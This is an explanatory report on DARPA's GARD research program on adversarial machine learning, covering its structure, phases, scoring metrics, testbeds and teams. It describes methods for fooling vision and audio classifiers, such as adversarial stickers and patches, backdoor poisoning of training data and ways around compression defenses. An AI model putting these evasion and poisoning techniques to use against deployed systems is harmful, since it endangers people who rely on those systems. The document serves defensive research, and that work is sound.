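# The structure of DARPA's GARD program: technical areas, phases, performers and budget

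## What GARD was for and how its work was divided

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research. DARPA paid companies and universities to study how attackers can fool machine learning systems and to build defenses that hold up against many kinds of attack. The program's founding document, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), is a solicitation dated 12 February 2019 that laid out 48 months of work. DARPA wrote it before choosing any teams, so it records the agency's plans rather than the work the teams did. The program ended around 2024.

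### Attacks and defenses in 2019

A deception attack, which researchers more often call an adversarial attack, is a deliberate change to a machine learning system's inputs or training data that makes the system behave wrongly. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA's press release announcing GARD, uses the standard example of an altered stop sign that software reads as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

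The stop-sign example in DARPA's press release comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers put black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign. An algorithm designed the pattern by searching for a small change to the sign's surface that would make the classifier give a chosen wrong label across many images taken at different distances and angles. It also penalized colors that a printer could not reproduce. The stickers produced the wrong label in 100% of images in the lab and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The press release slightly overstates the result by describing the target as a self-driving car. The researchers attacked road-sign classifiers that they had built themselves, and no vehicle was acting on the output.

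The stickers work on a trained model, which makes this an inference-time attack. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data instead. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues pasted a small trigger image onto stop signs in a set of training photographs and relabeled those photographs as speed-limit signs. Models trained on the altered set misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This kind of poisoning, in which a trigger sets off the wrong behavior, is called a backdoor.

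Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker has the full details of the model, including its weights. Eykholt and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. A blind attacker has neither the model's details nor the ability to query it, so it usually trains a substitute model, designs an attack on that, and relies on the attack transferring to the real target. Researchers had rarely studied blind attacks, but DARPA considered them important because they get around any defense that only hides the model.

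The best-known defense of the time was adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. They wrote the defender's problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) and S the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attacker's job: find the change within S that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the defender's: choose parameters that keep even that damage small. In practice, the training program takes a batch of examples and alters each one in repeated small steps that raise the loss, pulling the change back whenever it strays outside S. It then trains the model on the altered examples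 with their correct labels. The best resulting models kept an accuracy of more than 89% under the strongest attacks tried on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a harder set of small photographs.

The defense protects only against the kind of attack that S. Mądry and colleagues allowed, in which the attacker can change every pixel, but each by no more than a fixed small amount. A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. DARPA objected more generally that attacks measured in a different metric still get through, and added that the method was slow to train. Even so, the US standards agency, NIST (2025), still counts it among three classes of defense against inference-time attacks that have proved resilient. However, it usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and NIST says that how to design models that resist such attacks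 while staying accurate is an open problem.

### How DARPA set the program up

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it works mainly through contracts with industry, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories, and gives unusual freedom to its roughly 100 program managers, who are usually hired for three to five years. A program manager creates a program, selects its projects and can end them. These decisions need the agreement of the agency's leadership, but the manager does not have to consult peer reviewers. Each program starts from eight standard questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, which DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes as a test of whether the risk is worth taking. The agency then publishes a solicitation, organizations submit proposals, and those that win funding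 become the program's performers. Intel, for instance, led one GARD team together with Georgia Tech.

GARD's first program manager was Hava Siegelmann, of DARPA's Information Innovation Office. In the solicitation, DARPA set a proposal deadline of 11 April 2019 and told proposers to budget for a start on 1 December. It classed GARD as basic research and expected to place no restrictions on publishing the results.

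Several later press reports get these dates wrong. Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* and Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) covered the first notice of the program in January 2019, and DARPA held a meeting for prospective bidders on 6 February. In December 2021, DARPA released a set of GARD's testing tools to the public (DARPA, 2021), and Johnson, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, mistook the release for the program's launch. The same confusion probably explains the January 2022 date in ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024). The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries* also gives January 2022, yet in spring 2024 it presented the program as newly unveiled. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported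 that GARD was by then winding down.

### Why DARPA wanted it

DARPA's first complaint was that most defenses were designed against a single attack. Researchers would publish a defense, others would find an attack that bypassed it, and the cycle would start again. DARPA described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" about whether defense could ever keep up. The agency acknowledged a partial exception in adversarial training, which works against any algorithm that produces changes of the permitted kind. The later record supports DARPA's complaint, since NIST describes a long series of defenses that looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

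The underlying problem was that nobody had a general theory of why machine learning models are vulnerable. Some theoretical work even suggested that attacks on deep neural networks, the dominant type of model, were inevitable. Without a general theory, defenders could not tell which weaknesses they had missed or whether a given situation could be defended at all.

The agency also distrusted the existing tests. Much of the work on images used datasets too simple to show how a large system would perform, and most of it altered digital files, whereas a real attacker may have to alter an object in front of a camera. Researchers also often assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power and time. DARPA's *GARD*, the program's web page, calls the prevailing measures simplistic and possibly irrelevant to security. When Bruce Draper, who had taken over as program manager, released the testing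 tools in 2021, DARPA still described existing test methods as few and lacking in rigor. It added that researchers often believed a defense would work across a range of attacks, but then found that minor variations broke it.

### The three objectives and their technical areas

DARPA based three objectives on these complaints and divided them between two parts of the program, called technical areas (TAs). TA1 covered the first two objectives, and TA2 covered the third.

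| Technical area | Objective | Main deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| TA1.1, theoretical foundations | A sound theory of defensible AI | Design properties that raise or lower vulnerability; metrics for vulnerability and for attack strength; defense algorithms; limits on how far test results can be trusted; publications |
| TA1.2, principled defenses | General defense algorithms | Working versions of existing and new defenses; the scenarios in which they succeed; their computing needs and limits; test results; publications |
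| TA2, evaluation framework | Tests based on realistic scenarios | A testbed that other organizations can use; definitions of new test scenarios; results of tests on TA1's work; a library of published attacks and GARD defenses |

**TA1.1.** In every phase, a theory team had to make progress on at least one of four problems: how to measure robust generalization, what makes a system vulnerable or robust, which scenarios and algorithms are defensible, and what burden a defense imposes under a given threat. DARPA wanted performance bounds that depended explicitly on the threat and the available resources, so a proof that a defense works would have to specify the attacker and the computing power available. The teams could use the program's test scenarios, and DARPA encouraged but did not require them to use TA2's testbed. They had to share their theories with all the other performers and recommend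 to TA2 what constraints its scenarios should impose. Their metrics went into the testbed.

**TA1.2.** DARPA called this area the heart of the program. Its teams received theory from TA1.1, and scenarios and attacks from TA2 and the government's evaluator, with ample notice before each evaluation. They had to propose their own datasets for early development. They built defenses for systems that detect, locate or classify things, or predict what comes next. Every team had to cover still images and either audio or video, and could defend against poisoning attacks, inference-time attacks or both. At least one evaluation scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world. DARPA also asked the teams to identify the breaking points of their own algorithms. The teams sent their finished defenses to TA2 for testing and for the shared library.

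The **TA2** evaluation team had to build one testbed that could run all of these defenses on images, audio and video. The government was to give it a list of published attacks at the outset and revise the list before each evaluation. TA2 had to implement those attacks, add new ones as researchers published them, and adapt them to each scenario, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one. It also had to implement known defenses as baselines for the new ones. TA2 gave the testbed and its reference attacks to the TA1 teams and the government evaluator.

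GARD used only published attacks, and DARPA barred performers from inventing new ones. This restriction is open to criticism. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 defenses and argued that a new defense should be tested against attacks designed specifically for it, because well-known attacks are too easy a test. TA2's duty to adapt attacks partly addressed this, but adapting an attack to a setting is different from designing one to defeat a particular defense.

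### Keeping the builders away from the tests

An organization could submit proposals for both TA1 and TA2, but each proposal had to address only one of them, and no organization that won TA1 work could take any part in TA2. This rule was meant to prevent conflicts of interest, since a team that built both a defense and the test for it could bias the test, even unintentionally. DARPA applied the rule by CAGE code, the identifier a business uses when dealing with the federal government. DARPA expected to make several awards for TA1 and one for TA2, which would put competing defenses on the same testbed. It set no funding amounts in advance and reserved the right to fund all, some or none of the proposals.

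The rule still allowed a TA1 team to work on both TA1.1 and TA1.2. Because TA1.1's metrics fed into the testbed, a team could in principle help define the measures others would use to judge its own defenses.

The Government Evaluator was a separate body whose role the solicitation did not offer to bidders. It would devise each evaluation scenario, stating the threat and setting limits on what both attacker and defender could do. It would then run the evaluation on TA2's testbed, adding to the testbed where necessary. TA2 could suggest scenarios, though, and DARPA invited all performers to join the discussion.

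### What GARD left out

GARD dealt only with attacks that make a system behave incorrectly, so data theft, privacy attacks and model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model) were out of scope. In GARD, "inference attacks" meant attacks on a trained model while it is in use. Nextgov confused this with the term's meaning in privacy research when it told readers in January 2019 that inference attacks reveal what data went into a model.

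The program also excluded attacks on military systems and any extension to military datasets. DARPA wanted to learn about the limits of machine learning in general, so GARD's scenarios were not to imitate any specific operational system. Ordinary cybersecurity for systems that happen to contain machine learning was also out of scope. According to Route Fifty, the January notice named game theory as a possible source of inspiration, but the February solicitation excluded it unless a proposer could show that its methods were relevant to GARD's specific problems.

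GARD excluded general robustness to noise for a more technical reason. Random disturbances, such as static or bad weather, almost never produce the exact input that fools a model, so engineers planning for noise can disregard that input, but an attacker can produce it every time.

DARPA also rejected methods that only detect attacks, because detection does not fully address the problem. NIST cites evidence that supports this. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and later work found that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as defending against them. Detection could still form part of a defense. The approaches DARPA said GARD would consider included systems that detect an attack early and respond, for example by blocking further input. If a team used a detector, its evaluation would count the detector's errors, including false alarms.

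## The three phases and how success was measured

DARPA divided GARD's 48 months into three phases and planned harder tests for each successive phase. Teams would first defend systems with a single sensor, then systems with several sensors of the same kind, and finally systems that combined different kinds of sensors and could adjust to an attack.

### The plan for each phase

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
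|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Dates, assuming the planned December 2019 start | Dec 2019 to Nov 2020 | Dec 2020 to May 2022 | June 2022 to Nov 2023 |
| Sensors | One camera or one audio source | Several cameras or several audio sources | Different kinds together, such as audio and video |
| Tasks | Detect, locate and classify | The same, plus prediction | As in Phase 2 |
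| Attacks | Inference-time or poisoning, as each team chose | Adds black-box attacks, backdoors, combined attacks and more attacker resources | Adds white-box attacks and still more resources |
| Errors to reduce | None singled out | Misses | Errors that the attacker chose in advance |
| Reviews | Months 6 and 12 | Months 18, 24 and 29 | Months 36 and 42, with final delivery in month 48 |

Every team had to work on still images, for which DARPA wanted datasets at least as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Phase 1 would use ordinary color images, and later phases would add infrared images or images with depth readings. Audio teams would start by classifying sounds and recognizing speakers from a set of 20 who shared a language and an accent. Later they would predict sounds and transcribe speech from a limited vocabulary. Video teams would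 start by identifying and locating objects, and later make predictions. A team could also volunteer to work on another type of data, such as text or lidar (laser distance measurements).

DARPA had criticized defenses built for a single attack, so Phase 3 called for adaptive defenses that would adjust as the attack changed. DARPA also wanted "active" systems, which choose what data to collect. A camera might, for example, take a second image from another angle.

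Each phase required a physical-world evaluation, but other scenarios could be digital or simulated. DARPA planned to evaluate the teams twice a year, at meetings that alternated between the Washington and San Francisco areas. The main evaluations came toward the end of each phase, and the ones in between were less formal.

### The two main measures

DARPA built its measures from four accuracy figures:

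- **N:** accuracy with no attack and no defense
- **P:** accuracy under attack with no defense
- **B:** accuracy under attack with a known baseline defense
- **M:** accuracy under attack with the new defense

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) is the accuracy the new defense recovers divided by the accuracy the baseline recovers.

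$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

A DFOM of 1 means that the defense has undone all the damage. A DIBD above 1 means that it beats the baseline, for which DARPA's example was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. DARPA set a target for both measures in each phase, and a defense had to exceed both:

| Sensor type | Phase 1 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 2 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 3 (DFOM / DIBD) |
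|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Audio and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

Suppose an image classifier is right 90% of the time (N = 90). An attack cuts that to 10% (P = 10). The baseline defense raises it to 35% (B = 35), and a new defense raises it to 50% (M = 50). The attack removed 80 points and the new defense recovered 40 of them, so the DFOM is 40/80 = 0.5. The baseline recovered 25 points, so the DIBD is 40/25 = 1.6. The new defense passes Phase 1 and fails Phase 2 on both measures. It would have to raise accuracy above 66% to pass Phase 2 and above 86% to pass Phase 3.

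### Why a DIBD of 100 was nearly unreachable

The baseline defense has a DFOM of its own, (B − P)/(N − P). Dividing the new defense's DFOM by the baseline's gives the DIBD:

$$\frac{(M-P)/(N-P)}{(B-P)/(N-P)}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}=\text{DIBD}$$

In practice, a defense's DFOM can't exceed 1, which means recovering all of the loss. Its DIBD therefore can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. In the example above, the baseline recovered 31% of the loss, so even a perfect defense would have a DIBD of only 3.2. A DIBD above 100 requires a baseline that recovers less than 1%, so the Phase 3 targets for audio and video could be met only where the baseline recovered almost nothing. DARPA may have expected that, since there was little published work on defending either in 2019, but it did not explain the figure.

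DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing results across scenarios, because a scenario that is hard to defend should reduce the baseline's gain too. But the ratio becomes unstable when the baseline recovers very little. If the baseline's gain drops from 1 point to half a point, the DIBD doubles even though the new defense is no better.

Neither formula accounts for how much a defense reduces accuracy when there is no attack. DARPA also listed other measures, including detection errors, computing effort, training cost and energy use, and planned to consider them when judging the main scores. A defense could exceed its targets and still be impractical because it needed too much computing power.

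It is also unclear how DARPA meant to apply the targets. Scores vary with the inputs sampled, so DARPA wanted them shown as a histogram and required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values for a given attack. Read literally, this requires only the best tenth of samples to reach the target. DARPA may have meant that nine-tenths had to, which is far stricter.

### The rule on published attacks

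GARD limited teams to published attacks, including any that appeared during the program. If a team could not find enough of them for its research, the government would negotiate a change to the team's statement of work. The rule made the tests easier to compare and repeat, but one could object that known attacks make a defense look stronger than it is.

Recent evidence supports the objection. *ARMOR++* (2026) describes attacks on deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that identify AI-generated images. The researchers retrained a detector by adversarial training, using the same kind of repeated small steps as Mądry and colleagues. The strongest conventional attack they tried then succeeded 6.1% of the time. Their own attack, in which AI agents combine several methods, succeeded 19.8% of the time, so a tester using only the conventional attack would have measured less than a third of that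 failure rate. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the researchers had not tuned their attack to the defense. They write that a fully adaptive evaluation, with attacks tuned this way, must come before any broader claim of robustness.

The solicitation required the TA2 team to adapt attacks to each scenario, but not to each defense. The evaluators planned to adapt them to defenses as well. *Scenarios*, part of the documentation for GARD's testbed, Armory, lists white-box and adaptive attacks on the teams' defenses in scenarios dated as early as June 2020. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, a copy of the software's release notes, shows that the developers later added a way to override parts of a model for adaptive attacks. An evaluator could therefore adapt a published attack to a particular defense without inventing a new method. The program also released a set of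 defenses with known flaws. DARPA explained in 2021 that researchers could use them to practice finding flaws.

This answers much of the objection in principle, although the documentation doesn't show how well the evaluators carried it out. Armory's baseline tests were less thorough. For its test on overhead images, the developers designed the attack against the undefended model and then ran the same altered images through the defended one. *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, also from Armory, lacks some scores for defended models because the attack has to calculate how each small change to the input affects the output, and the baseline defense, JPEG image compression, blocked that calculation.

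Researchers had already published a way around this obstacle. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Intel, which had led a GARD team, describes the method. The attacker runs the real compression or distortion when computing the output, but treats it as if it changed nothing when working backward to find a better attack. This approximation is good enough because compression leaves an image looking much the same. Earlier researchers had used the method to break many defenses that filter their inputs.

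### The evaluations and their dates

GARD's evaluators worked in numbered rounds. The release notes mention rounds 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and Armory's documentation refers to settings for rounds 1 to 4. The table lists some of what the developers added for each round and the date of the software prepared for it. The dates come from Ecosyste.ms and are not the dates of the evaluations. The entries for rounds 2 and 4 are inferred from the order of the releases.

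| Round | Software released | Scenarios and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2020 | Overhead image classification, speaker recognition, video classification, poisoned training data |
| 2 (probable) | October to November 2020 | Object detection, speech transcription, combined radar and optical images |
| 3 | July 2021 | Object detection with patches inserted into photographs |
| 4 (probable) | October 2021 to January 2022 | Object detection and video tracking in CARLA, a driving simulator |
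| 5 | May to July 2022 | Attacks on depth readings as well as color; a new poisoning attack |
| 6 | October 2022 to January 2023 | Tracking of several pedestrians, overhead views in CARLA, poisoned audio |
| 7 | May to August 2023 | Poisoned training data for object detectors |
| 8 | October 2023 | A more general patch attack; updates to object detection poisoning |

DARPA planned seven reviews and a final delivery, which matches the number of rounds, eight. If each round corresponds to one of those points, the software for round 1 came about four months late, and the software for round 8 came a month before the planned end. That would put GARD close to its schedule, though the release records don't show when one phase ended and the next began. The program ran slightly longer than planned, judging by the *Armory open-source strategy*, in which Two Six Labs expected it to continue into 2024.

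The evaluators introduced some of the harder tests earlier than planned. DARPA had scheduled white-box attacks for Phase 3, but the June 2020 scenarios included them. The scenario combining radar with optical images was added in October 2020, when the plan still called for single sensors.

### How physical the tests were

*APRICOT* (2019) introduced the clearest physical-world material, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches. Each patch is meant to make an object detector report something that is not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The photographs show real attacks in real scenes, but the patches in them cannot be redesigned to suit a new defense.

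To get around this, later scenarios used green screens. Photographers placed a green panel in 15 scenes and took pictures from several distances, heights and angles. The testers could then insert any patch digitally and adjust it to the lighting in the photograph. The CARLA scenarios did the same in a simulated city. The later version of Armory's *Scenarios* calls these attacks "physical-like". Evaluators can tailor the attack, but the patch is never printed or photographed with a real camera.

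That omission can matter because printing can weaken an attack. Xu and colleagues used a standard digital attack to alter six photographs slightly, and a classifier got all six wrong. When they printed the altered photographs and photographed the prints, it got three right, because printing had destroyed part of the attack. When they used the method described above, which accounts for the printer and camera, it got all six wrong again. A simulation can therefore overstate the danger from an ordinary digital attack, and a test with crude printed attacks can understate what a careful attacker could do. Armory's documentation describes no live test with newly printed patches, so it is unclear how DARPA met its requirement for a physical evaluation in the later phases.

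### Published results

Armory's published results cover baseline defenses, not the ones that GARD's teams built. They include N, P and B but not M, which is needed to calculate a team's DFOM or DIBD. DARPA's 2021 announcement of the testing tools gives no scores. These sources contain no program-wide results and do not show whether any team met a target.

The baselines show how hard the problem was. In the simulated street scenes, a detector using color and depth scored 0.90 without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed objects and false detections. A patch attack reduced this to 0.50. The baseline defense raised it to 0.57, a DFOM of about 0.18, which is well short of the Phase 1 target. In overhead scenes, a detector using color alone fell from 0.60 to 0.04. These tests used only 20 and 15 images, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

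The same results put the DIBD targets in doubt. On overhead photographs, one attack cut accuracy from 93% to 6%, and JPEG compression brought it back up to 40%. With that compression as the baseline, even a defense that classified every image correctly would have a DIBD of only 2.8, below the Phase 3 target of 3. However, the developers had not tuned this attack to defeat the compression. A tuned attack would probably have lowered B and made the target easier to reach, so a weak attack can lower a team's DIBD while raising its DFOM.

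The target of 100 was out of reach for video. The developers tried 15 combinations of attack and strength on 100 clips, with video compression as the baseline. In five, compression recovered nothing or made matters worse, so the DIBD is undefined or negative. In the other ten it recovered at least one clip, and with only 100 clips no defense could recover more than 100 times as many. Against one attack, compression did so well that even a flawless defense would have missed the Phase 1 target of 1.3. For audio, MP3 compression increased the error rate in all six untargeted speech transcription tests that had a defended score, so any defense that helped would have a negative DIBD. The government's evaluators may have used other baselines and larger samples, but any sensible choice would have had to avoid both unreachable targets and negative scores for defenses that helped.

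Bruce Draper, GARD's program manager, said in 2023 in Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that researchers were getting better at defending and testing systems but still had no deep theory of the threats and their limits. Draper did not expect anyone to find a single defense that would stay perfect forever.

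## Who did the work

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD for most of its life, told the Open Source Initiative that the program had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the research and developed most of the defenses, while companies did most of the work on testing. On its program page, DARPA credits five organizations with GARD's public tools but does not list the teams that built defenses. Award records and the organizations' own announcements identify five more:

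| Organization | Technical area (inferred) | Type of award | Lead researcher | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Six Technologies | TA2 | Prime | Not confirmed | Armory testbed |
| IBM | Testing tools; area not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
| MITRE | Possibly the Government Evaluator | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | APRICOT, other datasets, test scenarios |
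| Google Research | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Self-study repository, tutorials |
| University of Chicago | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Some part of the public tools |
| Intel | TA1 | Prime | Jason Martin | Coherence techniques for object detection |
| Georgia Tech | TA1 | Probably Intel's subcontractor | Not confirmed | Same project as Intel |
| University of Maryland | TA1 | Prime | Tom Goldstein | Tested and certified defenses, theory |
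| University of Southern California | TA1 | Prime | Not confirmed | "Learning Robust Representations" |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | TA1 | Prime | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The award notices do not give technical areas, so those in the table are inferred from the work. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts and grants, lists three of the university awards: *Cooperative Agreement HR00112020007* with Maryland, *Cooperative Agreement HR00112020003* with the Toyota institute, and *Cooperative Agreement HR00112020009* with Southern California. DARPA made all three awards directly, between December 2019 and January 2020, so the recipients were prime awardees. The Toyota institute is separate from the University of Chicago, despite the similar name.

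### Who ran the testing

Two Six Technologies, formerly Two Six Labs, almost certainly held TA2. DARPA planned a single TA2 award, for a testbed, and Two Six built it. The company credits DARPA contract HR001120C0114 in the project's README (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*) but does not name a technical area. Two Six staff wrote most of the code, with smaller contributions from MITRE and IBM.

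The Government Evaluator is harder to identify, but the most likely candidate is MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. The evaluator's main job was to devise test scenarios, and DARPA says Armory relies heavily on datasets and scenarios from MITRE. But DARPA also describes MITRE's staff as GARD researchers, and a subcontractor to Two Six could have done the same work. IBM's position is also uncertain. Draper placed the company on the testing side, but IBM may have worked under Two Six or held its own award.

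### The toolbox and the testbed

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defenses. IBM's developers began it in 2017, before GARD started, and described it in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). ART gives classifiers from nine machine learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, the same interface, so a researcher can write an attack once and run it on models built with different software. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, counted 74 attacks and 37 defenses in ART. None of the other 27 tools they studied had more than 13 defenses.

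ART supplies the parts for an evaluation, and Armory runs it. Draper described ART as a tool for people who build AI systems and Armory as a tool for people who test them, including systems bought from someone else. A defense goes through the two as follows:

1. The team writes its defense to fit ART's standard defense interface. Testers can then swap attacks and defenses without rewriting either.
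2. Someone writes a configuration file that sets up the evaluation. Models, data and test scripts can come from Armory's own baselines or from outside.
3. The command `armory run` starts a Docker container, a packaged software environment that runs the same way on different computers.
4. Armory tests the model on ordinary inputs, then on attacked inputs, and then on attacked inputs with the defense switched on. It calculates accuracy or another suitable score each time.
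5. Armory saves the results and removes the container.

In the README for Armory's successor, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, Two Six describes the three tests in step 4. They correspond to N, P and M in DARPA's formulas, so they are enough to calculate a DFOM, but a DIBD also requires a run with the baseline defense.

The shared format lets an evaluator test competing teams' defenses against the same attack on the same data. The evaluator can also change the scenario to see whether a result holds up.

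### APRICOT and the practice defenses

MITRE had 20 volunteers photograph its printed patches for APRICOT in the summer of 2019, months before DARPA made the known GARD awards. The volunteers used cell phones and took the patches to public places, indoors and out. There were 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of 10 target objects and three object detectors.

MITRE's researchers adapted an earlier attack called ShapeShifter, two of whose authors, Cory Cornelius and Jason Martin, were later part of Intel's group. The attack depends on a method called Expectation over Transformation:

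$$\hat p=\arg\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T}\left[L\big(f_\theta(t(x,p)),\,y'\big)\right]$$

Here p is the patch, x a background image, t a random change of position, size or rotation, f the detector and y′ the object the attacker wants the detector to report. L measures how far the detector is from reporting that object. The attacker looks for the patch that gives the lowest average L over many backgrounds and changes. A patch designed for one exact view would probably fail when photographed from elsewhere.

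The patches worked less well when printed and photographed than when pasted into digital images. Of the digital patches designed for the detector Faster R-CNN, 50% made it report the chosen object and 89% made it report some false object. For the printed patches, the figures were 17% and 43%.

But *APRICOT* does not isolate the effect of printing, because the patches also appeared smaller in the photographs. They typically filled about 2% of a photograph, compared with 5% to 25% of a digital test image. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, the printed ones produced the chosen object more often than the digital ones (15% against 7%). The digital patches still produced a false object of any kind much more often (80% against 41%).

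MITRE also trained a detector to find the patches, using images with similar patches pasted in. It scored 0.943 for average precision, a measure that penalizes both missed patches and false alarms. A version trained on patches of random noise scored 0.936. The detectors had apparently learned to look for brightly colored, busy shapes, and most of their false alarms were objects of that kind. A patch that blends into its surroundings might therefore go undetected.

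*Segment and Complete* (2021) presents a defense that finds a patch and removes it before the object detector analyzes the image. For the paper, three annotators extended APRICOT by outlining each patch. MITRE had supplied only boxes, which include background around a round or tilted patch. The outlines let researchers check whether a defense has removed the right part of the image. DARPA said in its 2021 announcement that APRICOT lets users project things in 3D, but MITRE's paper describes only flat photographs and their labels.

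Google Research contributed the self-study repository, a set of deliberately flawed defenses for practice. DARPA calls them "test dummies", and each represents a common approach to defense. Draper said Google also wrote tutorials for the tools.

### The defense teams

**Intel and Georgia Tech.** Intel announced that its team would improve object detection in images and video through "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence". The company did not explain the terms, but they seem to mean checking whether a detection makes sense in context. A real stop sign, for example, should be in a plausible place in the scene, stay in view from one video frame to the next and appear among things usually found near a road. An attacker would then have to fool the detector and pass these checks too.

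Intel's researchers later tested how well an attacker could hide a patch. Xu and colleagues designed patches in the CARLA simulator with a variant of the method they had used on printed photographs. They replaced the simulator's graphics engine with a simpler renderer when working backward to improve a patch.

Without a patch, the detector scored 43.29% on AP50, a form of average precision that counts a detection as correct when its box overlaps the real object's box closely enough. Patches with unrestricted colors reduced the score to zero. The researchers then limited the change in each color value to 8 steps on a scale of 255, which made the patches hard for a person to notice. These patches still cut the score to 4.22%, and they would leave little to detect for defenses that look for strange colors and textures.

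The patch results come from a simulator, so they don't show that a printed patch would work as well. Proposing a new attack also appears to conflict with DARPA's ban on performers inventing attacks. However, the main technique was already known, and the paper appeared in November 2024, after the three university awards had ended. Xu and colleagues also wrote that no computationally efficient defense had come into wide use. Defenses that worked in tests or came with a proof usually required at least ten times as much computation to train or run a model.

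**University of Maryland.** Tom Goldstein led the group. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* lists its other members as John Dickerson, Furong Huang, Abhinav Shrivastava, David Jacobs and Jonathan Katz. Katz was a professor at George Mason University. The group planned to improve defenses against inference-time and poisoning attacks, prove that some defenses could withstand particular attacks, and extend the theory of why systems are vulnerable. They also wanted to study copyright detectors and stock-trading bots, which Goldstein believed no one had examined for such vulnerabilities. MITRE's researchers had already thanked Jacobs and Shrivastava for their advice on APRICOT.

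**Other GARD research.** Some papers credit GARD without making clear which team produced them. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) lists a GARD award whose number ends in FP-052. It presents a form of adversarial training meant to defend against a wider range of attacks, and defending more widely was DARPA's central aim for TA1.2.

*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021), also supported by GARD, deals with certified defenses, which come with a mathematical guarantee. It builds on randomized smoothing, a method by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the attacker makes only a small change, the noisy copies of the altered image closely resemble those of the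 original, so the most common answer stays the same. The guarantee covers any change whose total size is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A the share of copies that give the most common answer, p_B the share that give the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In practice, the defender can only estimate the two shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability. Suppose that σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. R is then about 0.64, if color values run from 0 to 1.

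That is a strict guarantee against a small attack. A sticker that turns a black square of 10 by 10 pixels white changes 300 color values by 1 each. The size of that change is √300, or about 17, which is far outside the guarantee.

Smoothing is also slow, because the model has to classify every noisy copy. The GARD-funded researchers added the noise to the model's internal representation of the image instead of the image, so only the later layers have to run repeatedly. They built the earlier layers from orthogonal operations, which do not stretch distances, so a small change to the image stays small in the representation. A guarantee proved for the representation therefore also applies to the image.

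### The program managers

Draper took over from Hava Siegelmann shortly before the research began, and said that the manager who started GARD had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. Draper had worked for many years on computer vision and machine learning at Colorado State University. In 2023, with DARPA's five-year limit approaching, Draper expected to return to academia in about six months. Alvaro Velasquez followed as program manager. Velasquez also co-wrote Xu and colleagues' paper with one of GARD's teams.

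### The open release

In December 2021, DARPA brought the tools together on a public GARD website. ART and APRICOT were already public, so the release was partly meant to get more people to use them. Draper compared the approach to cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite others to break them.

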